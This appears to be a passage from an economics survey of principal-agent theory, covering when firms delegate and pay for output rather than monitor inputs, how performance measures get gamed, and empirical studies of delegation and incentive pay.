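In this example, the drawback of rewarding output is that she sometimes pays for luck. When z = 0.2, the coin toss records a success one time in ten however little the agent does. She cannot recover these payments by charging him for the job, because his pay cannot go below zero. At q = 0.8, she would earn 0.248 on average by paying only for output, 0.250 by paying only for effort, and 0.262 with the best mixture of the two. The mixture is better by only about 5 percent, so a firm might reasonably do without one of the measures if it was expensive.

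A mixture is also not always best. The output rate reaches zero when q²u² equals z/(2(1 − z)), which happens at a q of about 0.59 with the values used here, and an agent who knows less than this should be paid for effort alone. Pay for output alone is best only if the measure has no noise. Between these limits, the rates shift gradually. If z falls from 0.2 to 0.1 at q = 0.8, the effort rate drops from 0.27 to 0.12 and the output rate rises from 0.29 to 0.42.

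In both formulas, q and u appear only as a product, so a wider spread of productivity has the same effect as better knowledge. It moves pay towards output, much as uncertainty does in Prendergast's model. But if q is zero, the spread has no effect. Uncertainty about productivity therefore favours output-based pay only to the extent that the agent knows something about what productivity will be.

Nannerup and Olsen (2014), in *Multitasking and performance measurement*, reached a similar conclusion for an agent with several activities. The principal can reward effort on one activity directly and can also reward a measure of the outcome. The agent's private knowledge and the other activities both lead the principal to rely more on the measure, even if it is poorly correlated with what she actually receives. This is perhaps surprising, since a poor measure may also give the agent more room to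 game it by raising the measured result without raising the true one.

### Noise and uncertainty that the agent can respond to

In the one-task example, noise lowers the output rate at the values used above, and a wider spread of productivity raises it. Both effects also appear in models where the principal pays for output alone. *Pay-Performance Sensitivity and Production Uncertainty* (Jan Zabojnik, 1996) shows that greater uncertainty about production can strengthen incentives if the agent learns something about it before he chooses his effort. *Volatility, Noise, and Incentives* (George Baker and Bjorn Jorgensen, 2003) uses "volatility" to mean uncertainty the agent can respond to. In its model, more volatility makes the best incentives stronger, and more noise makes them weaker.

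A small change to the standard model shows how volatility can have this effect. Let measured output be

x = ke + ε

where k is the productivity of effort, with mean 1 and variance v. The agent sees k before he chooses e, but he cannot respond to the noise ε, which has variance σ² as before. If effort costs him e²/2, he chooses e = βk and works harder when his effort is more productive. Leaving aside the risk that k itself adds to his income, the best piece rate is

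β = 1/(1 + rσ²/(1 + v))

With r and σ² both equal to 1, this is 0.5 when productivity never varies and 0.67 when v is 1. A higher piece rate makes the agent adjust his effort more strongly to k, which is worth more when k varies more. Noise still lowers the piece rate, for the same reason as in the standard model.

However, an agent paid for output earns more in productive periods than in unproductive ones, so volatility also makes his income riskier. If k is normally distributed and he evaluates risk by the standard model's rule, which is only approximate here, the piece rate at v = 1 is 0.52 instead of 0.67. With r = 0.25, it falls from 0.80 without volatility to about 0.75 with it. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always strengthen incentives, even when the agent can respond to it.

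Rantakari (2008), in *On the Role of Uncertainty in the Risk-Incentives Tradeoff*, argued against sorting uncertainty into types. He started from the link between uncertainty and the agent's choice of action, and derived conditions under which more uncertainty leads to stronger incentives. This approach seems better, because the same event can affect two jobs differently. A rise in fuel prices is noise for a driver who must follow a fixed route, but a driver who plans his own route can respond to it. Likewise, a change in crop prices was closer to noise for Rao's rice farmers, who could grow little else, than for his tobacco farmers.

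### A fixed share as the best guarantee

The principals in these models know which activities are possible and how likely each payoff is. A firm entering an unfamiliar country may know neither. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2012) models a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects that there are others, to which she cannot assign probabilities. She sees only output, and she judges a contract by the lowest average profit it could leave her with, whatever those other actions turn out to be. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, and the agent has limited liability, so his pay cannot fall below zero. Carroll proved that no contract guarantees her a higher average profit than the best contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output.

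Suppose the principal knows of one thing the agent can do, which costs him 25 and produces 100. If she were sure he had no other way to produce anything, she could pay him a quarter of output, which would just cover his cost and leave her with 75. But he would gain nothing from the work, so if he also had a way to produce a tiny amount at no cost, he would prefer it, and she would be left with almost nothing.

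Giving the agent half of output protects the principal better. He can now be sure of gaining 25, which is his half of 100 minus his cost of 25, so he will choose another action only if it gains him at least as much. His pay from that action must average at least 25, which means output must average at least 50 and the principal keeps at least 25. The fixed share lets her work out her own minimum profit from his minimum gain, even though she doesn't know what he will do.

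For any share β, her guarantee is (1 − β)/β times the gain the agent can be sure of. A larger share increases his gain but leaves her a smaller fraction of the output. With one known action, the best share is the square root of its cost divided by its average output, which is one half here. A share of 0.4 would guarantee her 22.5, and 0.7 would guarantee 19.3.

This formula contains no measure of uncertainty, so the share does not rise as the principal becomes more uncertain, whereas the value of output-based pay does rise in Prendergast's model. Carroll's model also assumes that the principal cannot observe inputs at all, so its result supports making pay proportional to output once she has decided to pay for output, but does not show that she should prefer output-based pay to monitoring inputs.

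Suppose the principal instead offers the agent a bonus of 50 for any output of 60 or more. The known work would still gain him 25. But he might also have a gamble that costs him nothing and produces 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. He would take the gamble because it gains him slightly more than 25 on average, and the principal would be left with an average of only about 5.

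Carroll's proof extends this reasoning to every contract. Each level of output gives a point on a graph, with the agent's pay on one axis and what is left for the principal on the other. Since an unknown action could lead to any mixture of these outcomes, her guarantee depends only on a straight line that runs below all the points. She can raise the agent's pay at each level of output until every point is on the line. The agent can now be sure of at least as much as before, and because her profit rises with his pay along the line, her guarantee is at least as good as before. If the new contract includes a fixed payment, she can remove it without affecting his choice, which leaves him with a fixed share of output.

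The fixed share is the single best contract if every known action, apart from doing nothing, could lead to any level of output. Otherwise, other contracts may do equally well. In the example, where the known work always produces 100, a bonus of 50 for reaching 100 would also guarantee the principal 25.

The result holds even if the principal allows for only one unknown action, as long as that action could be almost anything. If she could rule out everything except small variations on the actions she knows, a fixed share might no longer be best. The model therefore describes the firm's position better in Armenia than in Canada, where long experience has probably taught it what a manager can and cannot do. Asking the agent what he can do would not help the principal. Carroll showed that offering a menu of contracts and letting the agent choose according to the actions available to him cannot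 improve on the guarantee from a single contract.

The result requires limited liability. If the agent could bear losses, the principal could charge him 75 for the job and let him keep all the output. He would accept because the known work would cover his cost and the fee, and she would receive 75 whatever he did. Risk neutrality matters less. If the parties dislike risk, the best contract sets a straight-line relation between their utilities, the values they place on their incomes, instead of between the incomes themselves. When only the agent dislikes risk, his pay rises more and more steeply with output, because each extra unit of money is worth less to him than the one before.

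## When the measure of results can be gamed

The fixed share in Carroll's model protects the principal from actions she has not thought of, but only because the output she measures is the output she receives. If the agent can inflate the measured output, the fixed share protects her much less. Prendergast's result has a similar weakness because it requires a good measure of output that does not become less reliable as uncertainty about the right action rises.

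The result would still hold if the measure were only noisy, because the agent cannot respond to noise, but it can fail when he changes his behaviour to suit the measure.

One of Prendergast's examples is a construction manager who doctors the accounts of a failing project. Headquarters would cancel the project if it knew the truth, but the manager wants to continue because he gets a private benefit from it. If accounts were as easy to doctor in Canada as in Armenia, paying managers for profit would be less attractive in both countries, but it would still suit Armenia better. But accounting methods in Armenia may be less standardised, which would make accounts easier to doctor in the country where headquarters most needs to rely on the profit figure.

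His other example is a surgeon whose pay depends on how many patients die. The surgeon may avoid operating on the riskiest patients. In routine surgery, such as removing an appendix, colleagues reviewing his work would probably notice if he turned away a difficult case. Experimental surgery has fewer agreed guidelines, so he could more easily find a respectable reason to refuse.

### Effort that follows the measure

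An agent can game a measure without being dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an agent with several tasks may neglect the ones that nobody measures, which economists call the multitask problem. Their example is the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers did cheat, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to questions on the state's basic skills tests to improve her own performance rating.

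Suppose a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. The school asks her to spend 20 hours on basic skills and 20 on discussion, and she does. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, she earns more for each hour she moves from discussion to basic skills. Because she doesn't mind which she teaches, even a small bonus can lead her to move all 20 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the principal has a good, objective measure of one task and the agent responds strongly to incentives. More generally, the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the agent's attention, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be.

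George Baker showed in 1992 that a similar problem can arise with a single task. In his model, the agent knows when his effort will affect the measure strongly and when it will affect it weakly, and these need not be the times when his effort is most valuable. The less closely the two go together, the weaker the best incentive. For simplicity, Prendergast adds to his own model a measure for which they are unrelated. True output is still p + e, the payoff of the chosen activity plus effort. Measured output is

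p + μe

where μ is a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance s². Only the agent knows μ. When μ is 1.5, each unit of effort looks like one and a half units, and when it is 0.5, each unit looks like half a unit.

Prendergast sets the cost of effort at e²/2, so the right amount of effort is 1, which produces a net gain of 1/2. At a piece rate of β, the agent chooses e = βμ. His effort averages β and its cost averages β²(1 + s²)/2, so the expected gain from his effort is

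β − β²(1 + s²)/2

The best piece rate is therefore

β = 1/(1 + s²)

and the gain from effort falls to 1/(2(1 + s²)).

If μ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its variance is 0.25. With a piece rate of 1, the agent's effort is 0.5 when the measure understates his effort and 1.5 when the measure overstates it. He works the right amount on average, but the gain is 0.375 instead of 0.5, because the extra effort in one case adds more to his costs than the reduced effort in the other saves. Lowering the piece rate to 0.8 raises the gain to 0.4.

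The agent behaves exactly as he did in the previous section's model, where his true productivity k varied. In that model the variation made the best incentives stronger, because he worked harder when his work was worth more, but here it weakens them, because he works harder when his work only looks more valuable. An outsider who saw a worker's pay and effort, but not the true value of the work, could not tell the two cases apart.

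### When gaming is equally easy everywhere

If s² does not depend on σ, gaming acts like an additional fixed cost of output-based pay. For two activities that look identical beforehand, output-based pay is better when

σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2 + s²/(2(1 + s²))

The last term is new. With the monitoring costs and private benefit of the earlier example (m_e = 1, m_y = 3 and B = 0.2), the threshold for σ is 3.72 without gaming and 4.17 when s² = 1. The new term is below 1/2 for any s², so the threshold stays below about 4.61.

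Prendergast gets a similar result in a model where the agent can manipulate the accounts directly. The principal can measure output at no cost, but the agent can add any amount b to the measured figure by spending Kb²/2 on manipulation. If effort costs him ce²/2, the best piece rate is 1/(1 + c/K). With c = 1, it is 0.75 when K = 3 and 0.5 when K = 1. The principal offers a weaker incentive when K is lower because manipulation is cheaper. Gaming causes a total loss of 1/(2(c + K)), which includes both the lost effort and the resources wasted on manipulation. This loss does not depend on σ either, so a single threshold again separates input monitoring from output-based pay.

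### Whether the result reverses

Prendergast then lets gaming become easier as uncertainty rises:

s² = s₀² + gσ²

Here g measures how fast the distortion grows. The expected total gain from output-based pay becomes

σ/√π + 1/(2(1 + s₀² + gσ²)) + B/2 − m_y

The first term rises with uncertainty and the second falls. Prendergast writes that if g is large enough, the total must fall as uncertainty rises. He concludes that the original result reverses if g is large and output costs less to monitor than effort. The principal would then pay for output when uncertainty is low and monitor inputs when it is high. He adds that little can be said about intermediate levels.

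Prendergast's own formula does not support a lasting reversal. The distortion can at most cancel the gain from effort, which is no more than 1/2, while the gain from choosing the better activity grows without limit. He gives no numerical example, but we can construct one. Suppose m_e = 0.3, m_y = 0.1, s₀ = 0 and g = 100, and B is close to zero.

| σ | Total gain, paying for effort | Total gain, paying for output |
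|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Without uncertainty, output-based pay is better because it is cheaper to administer. At σ = 0.2, gaming removes four fifths of the gain from effort, and the better choice of activity does not make up for the loss. At σ = 1, gaming removes almost all of the gain from effort, but output-based pay is better again because the choice of activity is worth 0.56. Input monitoring is better only when σ is between about 0.10 and 0.50.

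The reversal is temporary even when g is large. With g = 100, the total gain from output-based pay falls until σ reaches about 0.23, then rises. With g = 10,000, it falls more steeply but starts to rise when σ is about 0.055. Once σ exceeds about 0.53, output-based pay is better in this example whatever the value of g.

The private benefit complicates this slightly, because the best piece rate for effort becomes tiny when the distortion is severe. At σ = 10 and g = 100, it is about 0.0001. Even if B is only 0.01, the agent would give up his favourite activity only for one worth 100 more, which is almost never available. A principal who used this rate would lose the benefit of delegation. If she raised the rate to 0.003, the agent's effort would cost about 0.04 more than it produced, but the gain from his choice of activity would be 5.49 out of a possible 5.64.

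Prendergast's warning is therefore correct over a limited range of uncertainty, and it could matter in practice if most jobs fall within that range. His formula does not imply that input monitoring is the better choice when uncertainty is very high.

### Gaming the choice of activity

The formula also leaves out the kind of gaming in Prendergast's two examples. It applies the same multiplier to every activity, so the agent still picks the activity with the highest true payoff, and only his level of effort is wrong. The surgeon who turns away risky patients may work as hard as he should, but on the wrong cases. The manager with the doctored accounts continues a project he ought to abandon. In both cases, gaming distorts the choice of activity, and getting that choice right is the reason for paying for output.

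Suppose the surgeon has time for only one of two patients. An operation would raise the first patient's chance of survival from 97 to 98 percent, and the second patient's from 20 to 60 percent. The second operation would increase the chance of survival by 40 times as much, but it carries a 40 percent risk of a death on the surgeon's record, compared with 2 percent for the first. If he cares about his record, he will operate on the first patient, who hardly needs the operation.

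The model with two normal payoffs can include this kind of gaming, although Prendergast does not work out the case. Let the measured payoff of each activity equal its true payoff plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The errors are unrelated to each other and to the true payoffs. The agent can foresee them, and at a piece rate of one he picks the activity with the highest measured payoff. The expected true payoff of his choice is then

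σ²/√(π(σ² + τ²))

This reduces to the familiar σ/√π when τ is zero. When τ is large compared with σ, he mostly picks the activity that scores best on the measure, and his choice is little better than a random one. In the earlier example, the choice had to be worth at least 2.1 to justify the extra cost of output-based pay. The table shows its value at σ = 4 and how large σ must be for that value to reach 2.1.

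| Standard deviation of the error, τ | Value of the agent's choice at σ = 4 | Threshold for σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 4.83 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 6.12 |

At σ = 4, output-based pay is worthwhile only in the case without error. But if τ stays fixed while σ rises, the true differences between activities eventually outweigh the errors. The same happens if τ rises in proportion to σ. For example, when τ equals σ, the threshold is 5.26.

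The outcome changes if τ grows with the square of σ. If τ = 0.25σ², the threshold rises to about 10.2. If τ = 0.5σ², the agent's choice is never worth more than 1.13, no matter how uncertain the setting is, so the principal should always monitor inputs. This limit on the gain removes the case for output-based pay, which distorted effort alone could not do.

A true reversal, with output-based pay at low uncertainty and input monitoring at all higher levels, can occur if measurement errors make the worst activities look best. This may well happen with doctored accounts, since managers have the strongest reason to falsify results when a project is losing money. If τ = 2σ and the correlation between an activity's error and its true payoff is −0.8, the activity with the higher measured payoff is usually the worse one. Paying for output then yields an average payoff of about −0.25σ, compared with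 zero for a random choice. If output also costs 0.2 less to monitor than effort, and B is close to zero, output-based pay is better than input monitoring when σ is below about 0.79 and worse at every higher level.

Lowering the piece rate also helps less when the agent is choosing between activities. When gaming distorts effort, a lower rate reduces the damage because the agent responds less to the misleading measure. But an agent choosing between two activities compares their measured payoffs, and the ranking is the same at a piece rate of 0.1 as at a rate of one. He therefore makes the same mistakes unless the rate is so low that he just picks the activity he personally prefers.

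Whether to judge an agent by results in an uncertain setting therefore depends mainly on whether the measure still ranks the agent's options correctly. A franchisee's profit probably does so fairly well, since an outlet that sells the wrong products will eventually earn less. A surgeon's mortality rate may not, because it depends so much on which patients he accepts. Prendergast similarly expects uncertainty and output-based pay to go together in franchising, sharecropping and executive pay, but not in exploratory surgery.

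### Delegation with weaker incentives

In Prendergast's model, a principal who lets the agent choose his activity freely also pays him for output. But Rohlfing-Bastian and Schöttner (2017) show in *Incentives and the Delegation of Task Assignment* that a poor measure can lead the principal to give the agent more discretion and weaker incentives at the same time.

In their model, two workers each have their own task, and one of them must take on an extra task, such as answering a customer's request or standing in for an absent colleague. One worker learns whether the extra task would take him more or less effort than his colleague. The principal can assign the extra task in advance, without knowing this, or let the informed worker decide who does it. She cannot observe effort, so she pays each worker a bonus that depends on a shared measure of performance.

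If the informed worker decides who does the extra task, he is tempted to leave it to his colleague. When his colleague does it, the shared measure improves and the informed worker's expected pay rises without any effort on his part. When he does it himself, his effort uses up half of the extra pay he can expect. With equal bonuses, he therefore takes the task only if his cost of effort is at most half his colleague's.

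When the measure weights every task in proportion to its true value, the principal never lowers the informed worker's bonus when she delegates. If his possible cost advantage is large enough, she can delegate, pay both workers the ordinary bonus and get the best possible result. If the advantage is smaller, she has to raise his bonus and cut his colleague's to persuade him to take the task when he should. If it is smaller still, she assigns the task herself.

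When the measure is distorted, delegating can lower the bonus instead. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the three tasks are equally valuable, but the extra task counts three times as much in the measure as either of the others. The extra task costs the informed worker either a quarter of what it costs his colleague or five times as much. Suppose the chance of the lower cost is 20 percent. If the principal assigned the task in advance, Rohlfing-Bastian and Schöttner's formulas imply that she would give it to the colleague and set the informed worker's bonus at 1, which is right for his own task. She earns about 8 percent more by delegating. The best bonus for the informed worker is then only 0.41, because he does the extra task one time in five and a bonus of 1 would make him put far too much effort into it.

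The distorted measure also makes delegation less attractive. With an accurate measure and the same costs, the principal would delegate no matter how likely the informed worker was to have the lower cost. With the distorted measure, she delegates only if that probability is between about 12 and 55 percent. Outside this range, she is confident enough about who should do the task to assign it herself, which lets her set each worker's bonus to suit the tasks he will do.

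In this model, unlike Prendergast's, the agent's private knowledge is about his own costs, and the principal cannot pay for effort directly. The model implies that a firm that gives its employees more discretion and lower bonuses may be responding sensibly to a bad measure. It does not show that more uncertainty leads to weaker incentives in general.

### Monitoring inputs as well as results

A principal with a poor measure of output could monitor both inputs and output, an option Prendergast mentions in a footnote but leaves out of his analysis of the reversal. She would pay the agent for the right amount of effort and add a small share of measured output, so that the agent still cares which activity he chooses. Prendergast expects this to be the best arrangement when uncertainty is high enough, provided the combined monitoring costs are not too large.

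In the example with g = 100, monitoring both effort and output costs 0.4. At σ = 0.2, the total gain is 0.21, compared with 0.20 from paying for effort alone and 0.11 from paying for output alone. At σ = 1, it is 0.66, compared with 0.47 for output alone. Monitoring both therefore removes most of the range in which the distortion made input monitoring the better choice. However, observing effort can recover at most the half unit lost to gaming, so it is not worth adding to output-based pay if it costs more than that, as it did in the earlier example, where m_e was 1.

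Observing effort does little to help a principal whose agent games the measure through his choice of activity. A hospital could confirm that a surgeon worked a full day and still not know whether he operated on the right patients. It would do better to have someone else assign his patients, or to adjust his mortality rate for how ill they were. The first remedy reduces his discretion, and the second requires the hospital to know roughly how risky each operation is, which is hardest to judge in experimental surgery.

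Holmstrom and Milgrom describe restrictions of this kind as substitutes for incentives. A firm can encourage an agent to work on a task by rewarding that task or by making other tasks less attractive. They predict that a salesperson who earns mostly commission will be free to do more personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. The bureaucrat's wage gives him no such reason, so the firm restricts what he can do. On this argument, agents whose results are hard to measure should have both weaker incentives and less freedom.

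Another of their remedies is to divide the work differently. If one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, the firm can offer the first person strong incentives without drawing effort away from the other tasks. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking, and tie only the first teacher's pay to test scores. This works only if the tasks can be separated, so it would not help the construction firm, whose manager has to make many connected decisions about the same project.

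Input monitoring has a multitask problem too, because the principal can seldom observe every input. A clinic can count how many patients a doctor treats but not how much care each one receives, so paying per patient treated encourages the doctor to hurry. Even a poor measure of results can reduce this problem, because results also depend on the unobserved inputs. This is one reason the principal in Nannerup and Olsen's model keeps using such a measure. They cite general practitioners in Great Britain, who are paid both for the treatment they provide and for their patients' health results.

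## What data on firms and workers show

Prendergast's argument makes predictions about delegation as well as pay, so a proper test needs data on both. Uncertainty about the right action should lead firms to delegate more, and delegation should lead them to tie pay more closely to results. Among jobs with the same amount of delegation, uncertainty should be unrelated to how closely pay is tied to results, or negatively related if agents dislike risk.

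A researcher should look for a fall in the estimated effect of uncertainty on the piece rate when the study holds delegation fixed. Suppose each unit of uncertainty raises delegation by a, and each unit of delegation raises the piece rate by d. Each unit of uncertainty also directly lowers the piece rate by b, because agents need compensation for risk. A study that ignores delegation will find that each unit of uncertainty changes the piece rate by ad − b, while a study that holds delegation fixed will find a change of −b. With a = 0.5, d = 0.4 and b = 0.1, holding delegation fixed moves the estimate from +0.1 to −0.1. With b = 0.3, it moves the estimate from −0.1 to −0.3.

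Under the theory, the overall relation can therefore be positive or negative, but it must become less positive or more negative once the researcher controls for delegation.

### Franchise contracts

The eight studies that link franchising to the difficulty of supervision address only part of this chain. They measured difficulty mainly by geography. Prendergast takes their agreement as support for his assumption that firms turn to output-based pay when monitoring inputs is costly. But distance makes it harder to see whether a manager is working without making it harder to know what he should be working on. The standard theory also predicts stronger incentives where effort is hard to observe, so their findings fit both theories.

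A 1992 study by Francine Lafontaine comes closer, because it examined both the decision to franchise and the terms of the contract. She measured risk by the proportion of outlets in a sector that had closed. Chains franchised significantly more in riskier sectors, as Prendergast's argument predicts. Among franchisees, however, she found only a weak negative relation between risk and the royalty rate, with a t-statistic of 1.4. If there were no true relation, chance would produce an estimate at least that strong about one time in six.

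A higher royalty lowers the franchisee's piece rate, so if chains protected risk-averse franchisees by weakening their incentives, royalties would be higher in risky sectors. Lafontaine finds a weak relation in the opposite direction, with slightly stronger incentives in riskier sectors. Prendergast reads this result as support for his model, in which uncertainty affects whether a chain delegates but not how it pays the people it delegates to. That reading seems fair, although a single imprecise estimate cannot show that the relation is zero.

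He also suggests why studies of executives have found no clear pattern. If boards rarely constrain their chief executives, chief executives have wide discretion everywhere, and uncertainty cannot increase it much. In the algebra above, a is then close to zero, which explains why the studies do not show a consistently positive relation. But with a at zero, only the cost of risk remains, so the relation should be negative. Only three of the eleven studies he counted found that.

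### Controlling for delegation

Foss and Laursen (2005), in *Performance pay, delegation and multitasking under uncertainty and innovativeness*, ran what they believed to be the first test of Prendergast's theory. They used a 1996 survey of Danish firms and kept the 993 respondents with more than 30 employees. Firms reported what share of their workforce had delegated responsibility and what share received performance pay other than piece work, choosing from none, less than a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. About 53 percent used no performance pay, but only 10 percent reported no delegation.

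Foss and Laursen measured uncertainty in three ways. The first was the variance of profits in the firm's industry, calculated from official records for 1992 to 1994. The second was whether the firm had recently launched a product that was new to itself, to Denmark or to the world. The third was whether managers thought competition had increased.

Performance pay was more common in industries with more variable profits (p < 0.001). Where the variance of profit as a fraction of value added was 0.1 higher, firms were about 12 percentage points more likely to use at least some performance pay. Firms that had launched a product new to the world were about 19 points more likely to do so. Greater competition made no difference.

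Foss and Laursen then took delegation into account in more than one way, and the results for profit variance disagreed.

| Model of performance pay | Delegation included | Estimate for profit variance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels of use, estimated alone | No | 3.05 | below 0.001 |
| Four levels of use, estimated alone | Yes | 2.84 | below 0.001 |
| Any use or none, estimated alone | Yes | not reported | 0.101 |
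| Any use or none, estimated jointly with delegation | Yes | 1.48 | 0.149 |

Controlling for delegation barely changes the estimate in the four-level model, which counts against Prendergast's explanation. In the joint model, the estimate is no longer significant, as he predicted.

The joint model allows for unmeasured features of a firm that influence both delegation and bonuses, while the four-level model assumes there are none. For example, managers who follow new ideas about personnel policy might introduce both. To estimate the joint model, however, Foss and Laursen had to reduce each answer to yes or no, so a firm that gave bonuses to a tenth of its workers counted the same as one that gave them to everybody. This loss of detail explains at least part of the disagreement between the models, because the estimate also lost significance when they used yes-or-no answers without the joint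 model.

Reducing the answers harms the measure of delegation even more. Since nearly every firm delegated to somebody, the joint model compares 890 firms that delegated at all with only 103 that did not. It cannot distinguish a firm that trusted a few supervisors from one that gave most of its staff discretion. The estimate of 1.48, with a p-value of 0.149, also does not show that the direct link has vanished. Its implied standard error is about 1.03, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 3.5, a range that includes 2.84.

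The results for innovation are less favourable to the theory. Firms with products new to the world used more performance pay even after the researchers controlled for delegation, with p-values of 0.003 in the four-level model and 0.005 in the joint one. Either innovation also affects pay other than through delegation, or the survey measured delegation too crudely to capture its full effect. Foss and Laursen acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the measures, the method or the theory is at fault.

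The evidence linking uncertainty to delegation was also mixed. Firms that had launched a product that was new to them delegated more, but profit variance did not significantly predict delegation in the four-level model (p = 0.29) and narrowly missed significance in the joint model (p = 0.051).

Another result fits the idea that uncertainty matters only if the agent has useful knowledge. Foss and Laursen divided the firms by industry and found no significant relation between profit variance and performance pay in industries they classed as low in knowledge, such as construction, retailing and cleaning. The estimate there was 1.10, compared with 6.74 in medium-knowledge industries and 8.86 in high-knowledge industries such as pharmaceuticals and consultancy. The last two estimates were both significant but too imprecise to rank against each other.

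They also tested a prediction they drew from Holmstrom and Milgrom, that firms give agents less freedom when risk makes their performance harder to measure. The Danish data do not support this prediction, because innovative firms made more use of planned job rotation and of quality circles, in which employees meet to discuss improvements. Neither practice measures freedom very well, though, since an employer who plans the rotation may still prescribe every task.

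DeVaro and Kurtulus (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, used a 1998 survey of British workplaces and measured risk by whether the market for a workplace's main product was turbulent. They found that workers had more authority in riskier settings and that workers with more authority were more likely to have incentive pay. The overall relation between risk and incentive pay was still negative, and it became stronger when they controlled for authority.

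The sign of the overall relation differs between British and Danish workplaces, but both results can fit the algebra of the chain. The British result fits better because its estimate moved in the required direction, whereas the Danish estimate moved clearly only in the joint model. In Britain, the cost of risk may have outweighed the effect of delegation. A turbulent market may also contain more noise than the Danish measures did, and less that a worker can respond to.

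### Uncertain tasks and uncertain markets

In *Uncertainty, Task Environment, and Organization Design*, Ben-Ner, Kong and Lluis (2011) separated uncertainty that workers can respond to from uncertainty that they cannot. They surveyed firms in Minnesota between 1994 and 1996 and analysed 530 of them. They asked about core employees, the largest group of workers who directly make the product or provide the service, such as assembly workers in a car factory or programmers in a software company.

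Their measure of internal uncertainty combined ratings of how complex, variable and non-routine these workers' tasks were. Their measure of external uncertainty was the variation in net income in the firm's industry over the previous five years. A waiter can respond to an unusual customer request, but he can do little about a recession in the restaurant trade.

Firms with more internal uncertainty were more likely to delegate. An increase of one standard deviation in internal uncertainty was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance that workers had substantial control over how they did their jobs, and about 8 points in the chance that the firm used self-managed teams. Firms that delegated were also 27 to 51 percentage points more likely to use output-based pay, depending on the type of pay. When Ben-Ner and colleagues controlled for delegation, the relation between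 internal uncertainty and output-based pay became weaker, as it should if Prendergast's argument is correct.

External uncertainty had no significant relation with individual or group incentives, but firms facing more of it were less likely to use deferred profit-sharing, which pays workers part of the firm's profits at a later date. An increase of one standard deviation in external uncertainty went with a fall of about 7 percentage points in the chance that a firm used the scheme. The standard theory predicts this for noise, and a core employee has much less influence over the profits of a whole firm than over the quality of his own work. A researcher with only the industry figures would have concluded that uncertainty discourages output-based pay or makes no difference to it.

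The Minnesota survey also asked about monitoring, although only 305 firms could be included in that analysis. Supervisors monitored workers less closely when tasks were more uncertain, which supports Prendergast's view that monitoring inputs is less useful for such tasks. But firms that monitored more were, if anything, more likely to use individual incentives. This fits better with a model in which the principal rewards both inputs and results than with one in which she chooses between them. The link between delegation and incentives weakened once Ben-Ner and colleagues added monitoring, training, promotion and job security to the analysis, and they concluded that earlier studies had overstated it.

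### Salespeople who may cut the price

Most of these surveys measure delegation by asking a manager for a general impression. *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, by Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016), measures it more exactly, as the largest discount a salesperson may offer without asking a superior. It covers 261 manufacturers of industrial equipment and one salesperson at each. The salespeople's output-based pay was also unusually easy to measure, because it was almost entirely a fixed commission on sales.

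The firm lets a salesperson cut the price because he may discover what the machine is worth to a particular customer. But his commission depends on revenue rather than profit, so he ignores the cost of making the machine. Suppose that machines cost 20 to produce and that customers value them at anything from 40 to 100, with every value equally likely. A salesperson who knows nothing about the customer maximises expected revenue by charging 50, but a price of 60 would maximise the firm's expected profit. If he learns that the customer values the machine at 45, he will charge 45, and the firm earns 25 on a sale it would have lost at 60.

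How much freedom the salesperson should have therefore depends on how often he learns the customer's valuation. If he never learns it, the firm should forbid any price below 60. If he learns it one time in ten, the best minimum is about 58. If he learns it one time in five, the firm does best with no minimum, provided his knowledge does not depend on his freedom to set prices. In Lo and colleagues' model, his knowledge depends partly on his effort, and a higher commission gives him more reason to learn the valuation.

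The data fit the model on this point. A commission rate one percentage point higher was associated with a maximum discount 2.87 points higher. The average salesperson sold $1.7 million of equipment a year, so an extra discount of that size on every sale would total about $50,000 a year. Salespeople who had been with the firm longer, or whom their managers considered more skilled, also had more freedom to set prices.

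But salespeople had less freedom where industry demand was less predictable or technology was changing faster, though the estimates were not always statistically significant. This is the opposite of the prediction that uncertainty leads to more delegation. Lo and colleagues argue that a large manufacturer, with its own analysts and engineers, knows more about such trends than its salespeople do, and that rapid change makes what salespeople learned from earlier customers less useful. Salespeople tended to have more freedom where customers differed more from one another, which they can learn about themselves, but this estimate was no longer significant when the researchers added all their control variables.

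The explanation is plausible, and it agrees with Jensen and Meckling's point that people at the top can have specific knowledge too. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can explain a positive relation by saying that agents know more and a negative one by saying that principals do. Testing the theory therefore requires a separate measure of who knows more. Tenure and skill are such measures, and the results for both were as the theory predicts.

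These manufacturers also make their decisions in a different order from the firm in Prendergast's model, which delegates first and then adds incentives to keep the agent's choices in line. The manufacturers set commission rates for a whole sales force and then decide how much freedom to give each person. When Lo and colleagues estimated both decisions together, they found that commission affected delegation but not the reverse. In this trade, strong incentives seem to make it safer to delegate. This explanation and Prendergast's both predict that delegation and output-based pay will occur together, so finding them together does not favour either one.

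### Professional jobs

Earlier studies had found a link between delegation and output-based pay among bank-branch managers and divisional managers as well as ordinary workers. In a large sample of British workplaces, Prasad and DeVaro (2013), in *The Relationship Between Delegation and Incentives Across Occupations*, found that delegation and incentives went together in most occupations. But in professional, technical and scientific occupations, which they class as complex, workers with more delegated authority had weaker incentives.

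Their explanation is that one measure of performance has to guide both the agent's choice of task and his effort. If tasks differ enough in risk and return, and effort is hard to measure, more delegation can go with weaker incentives.

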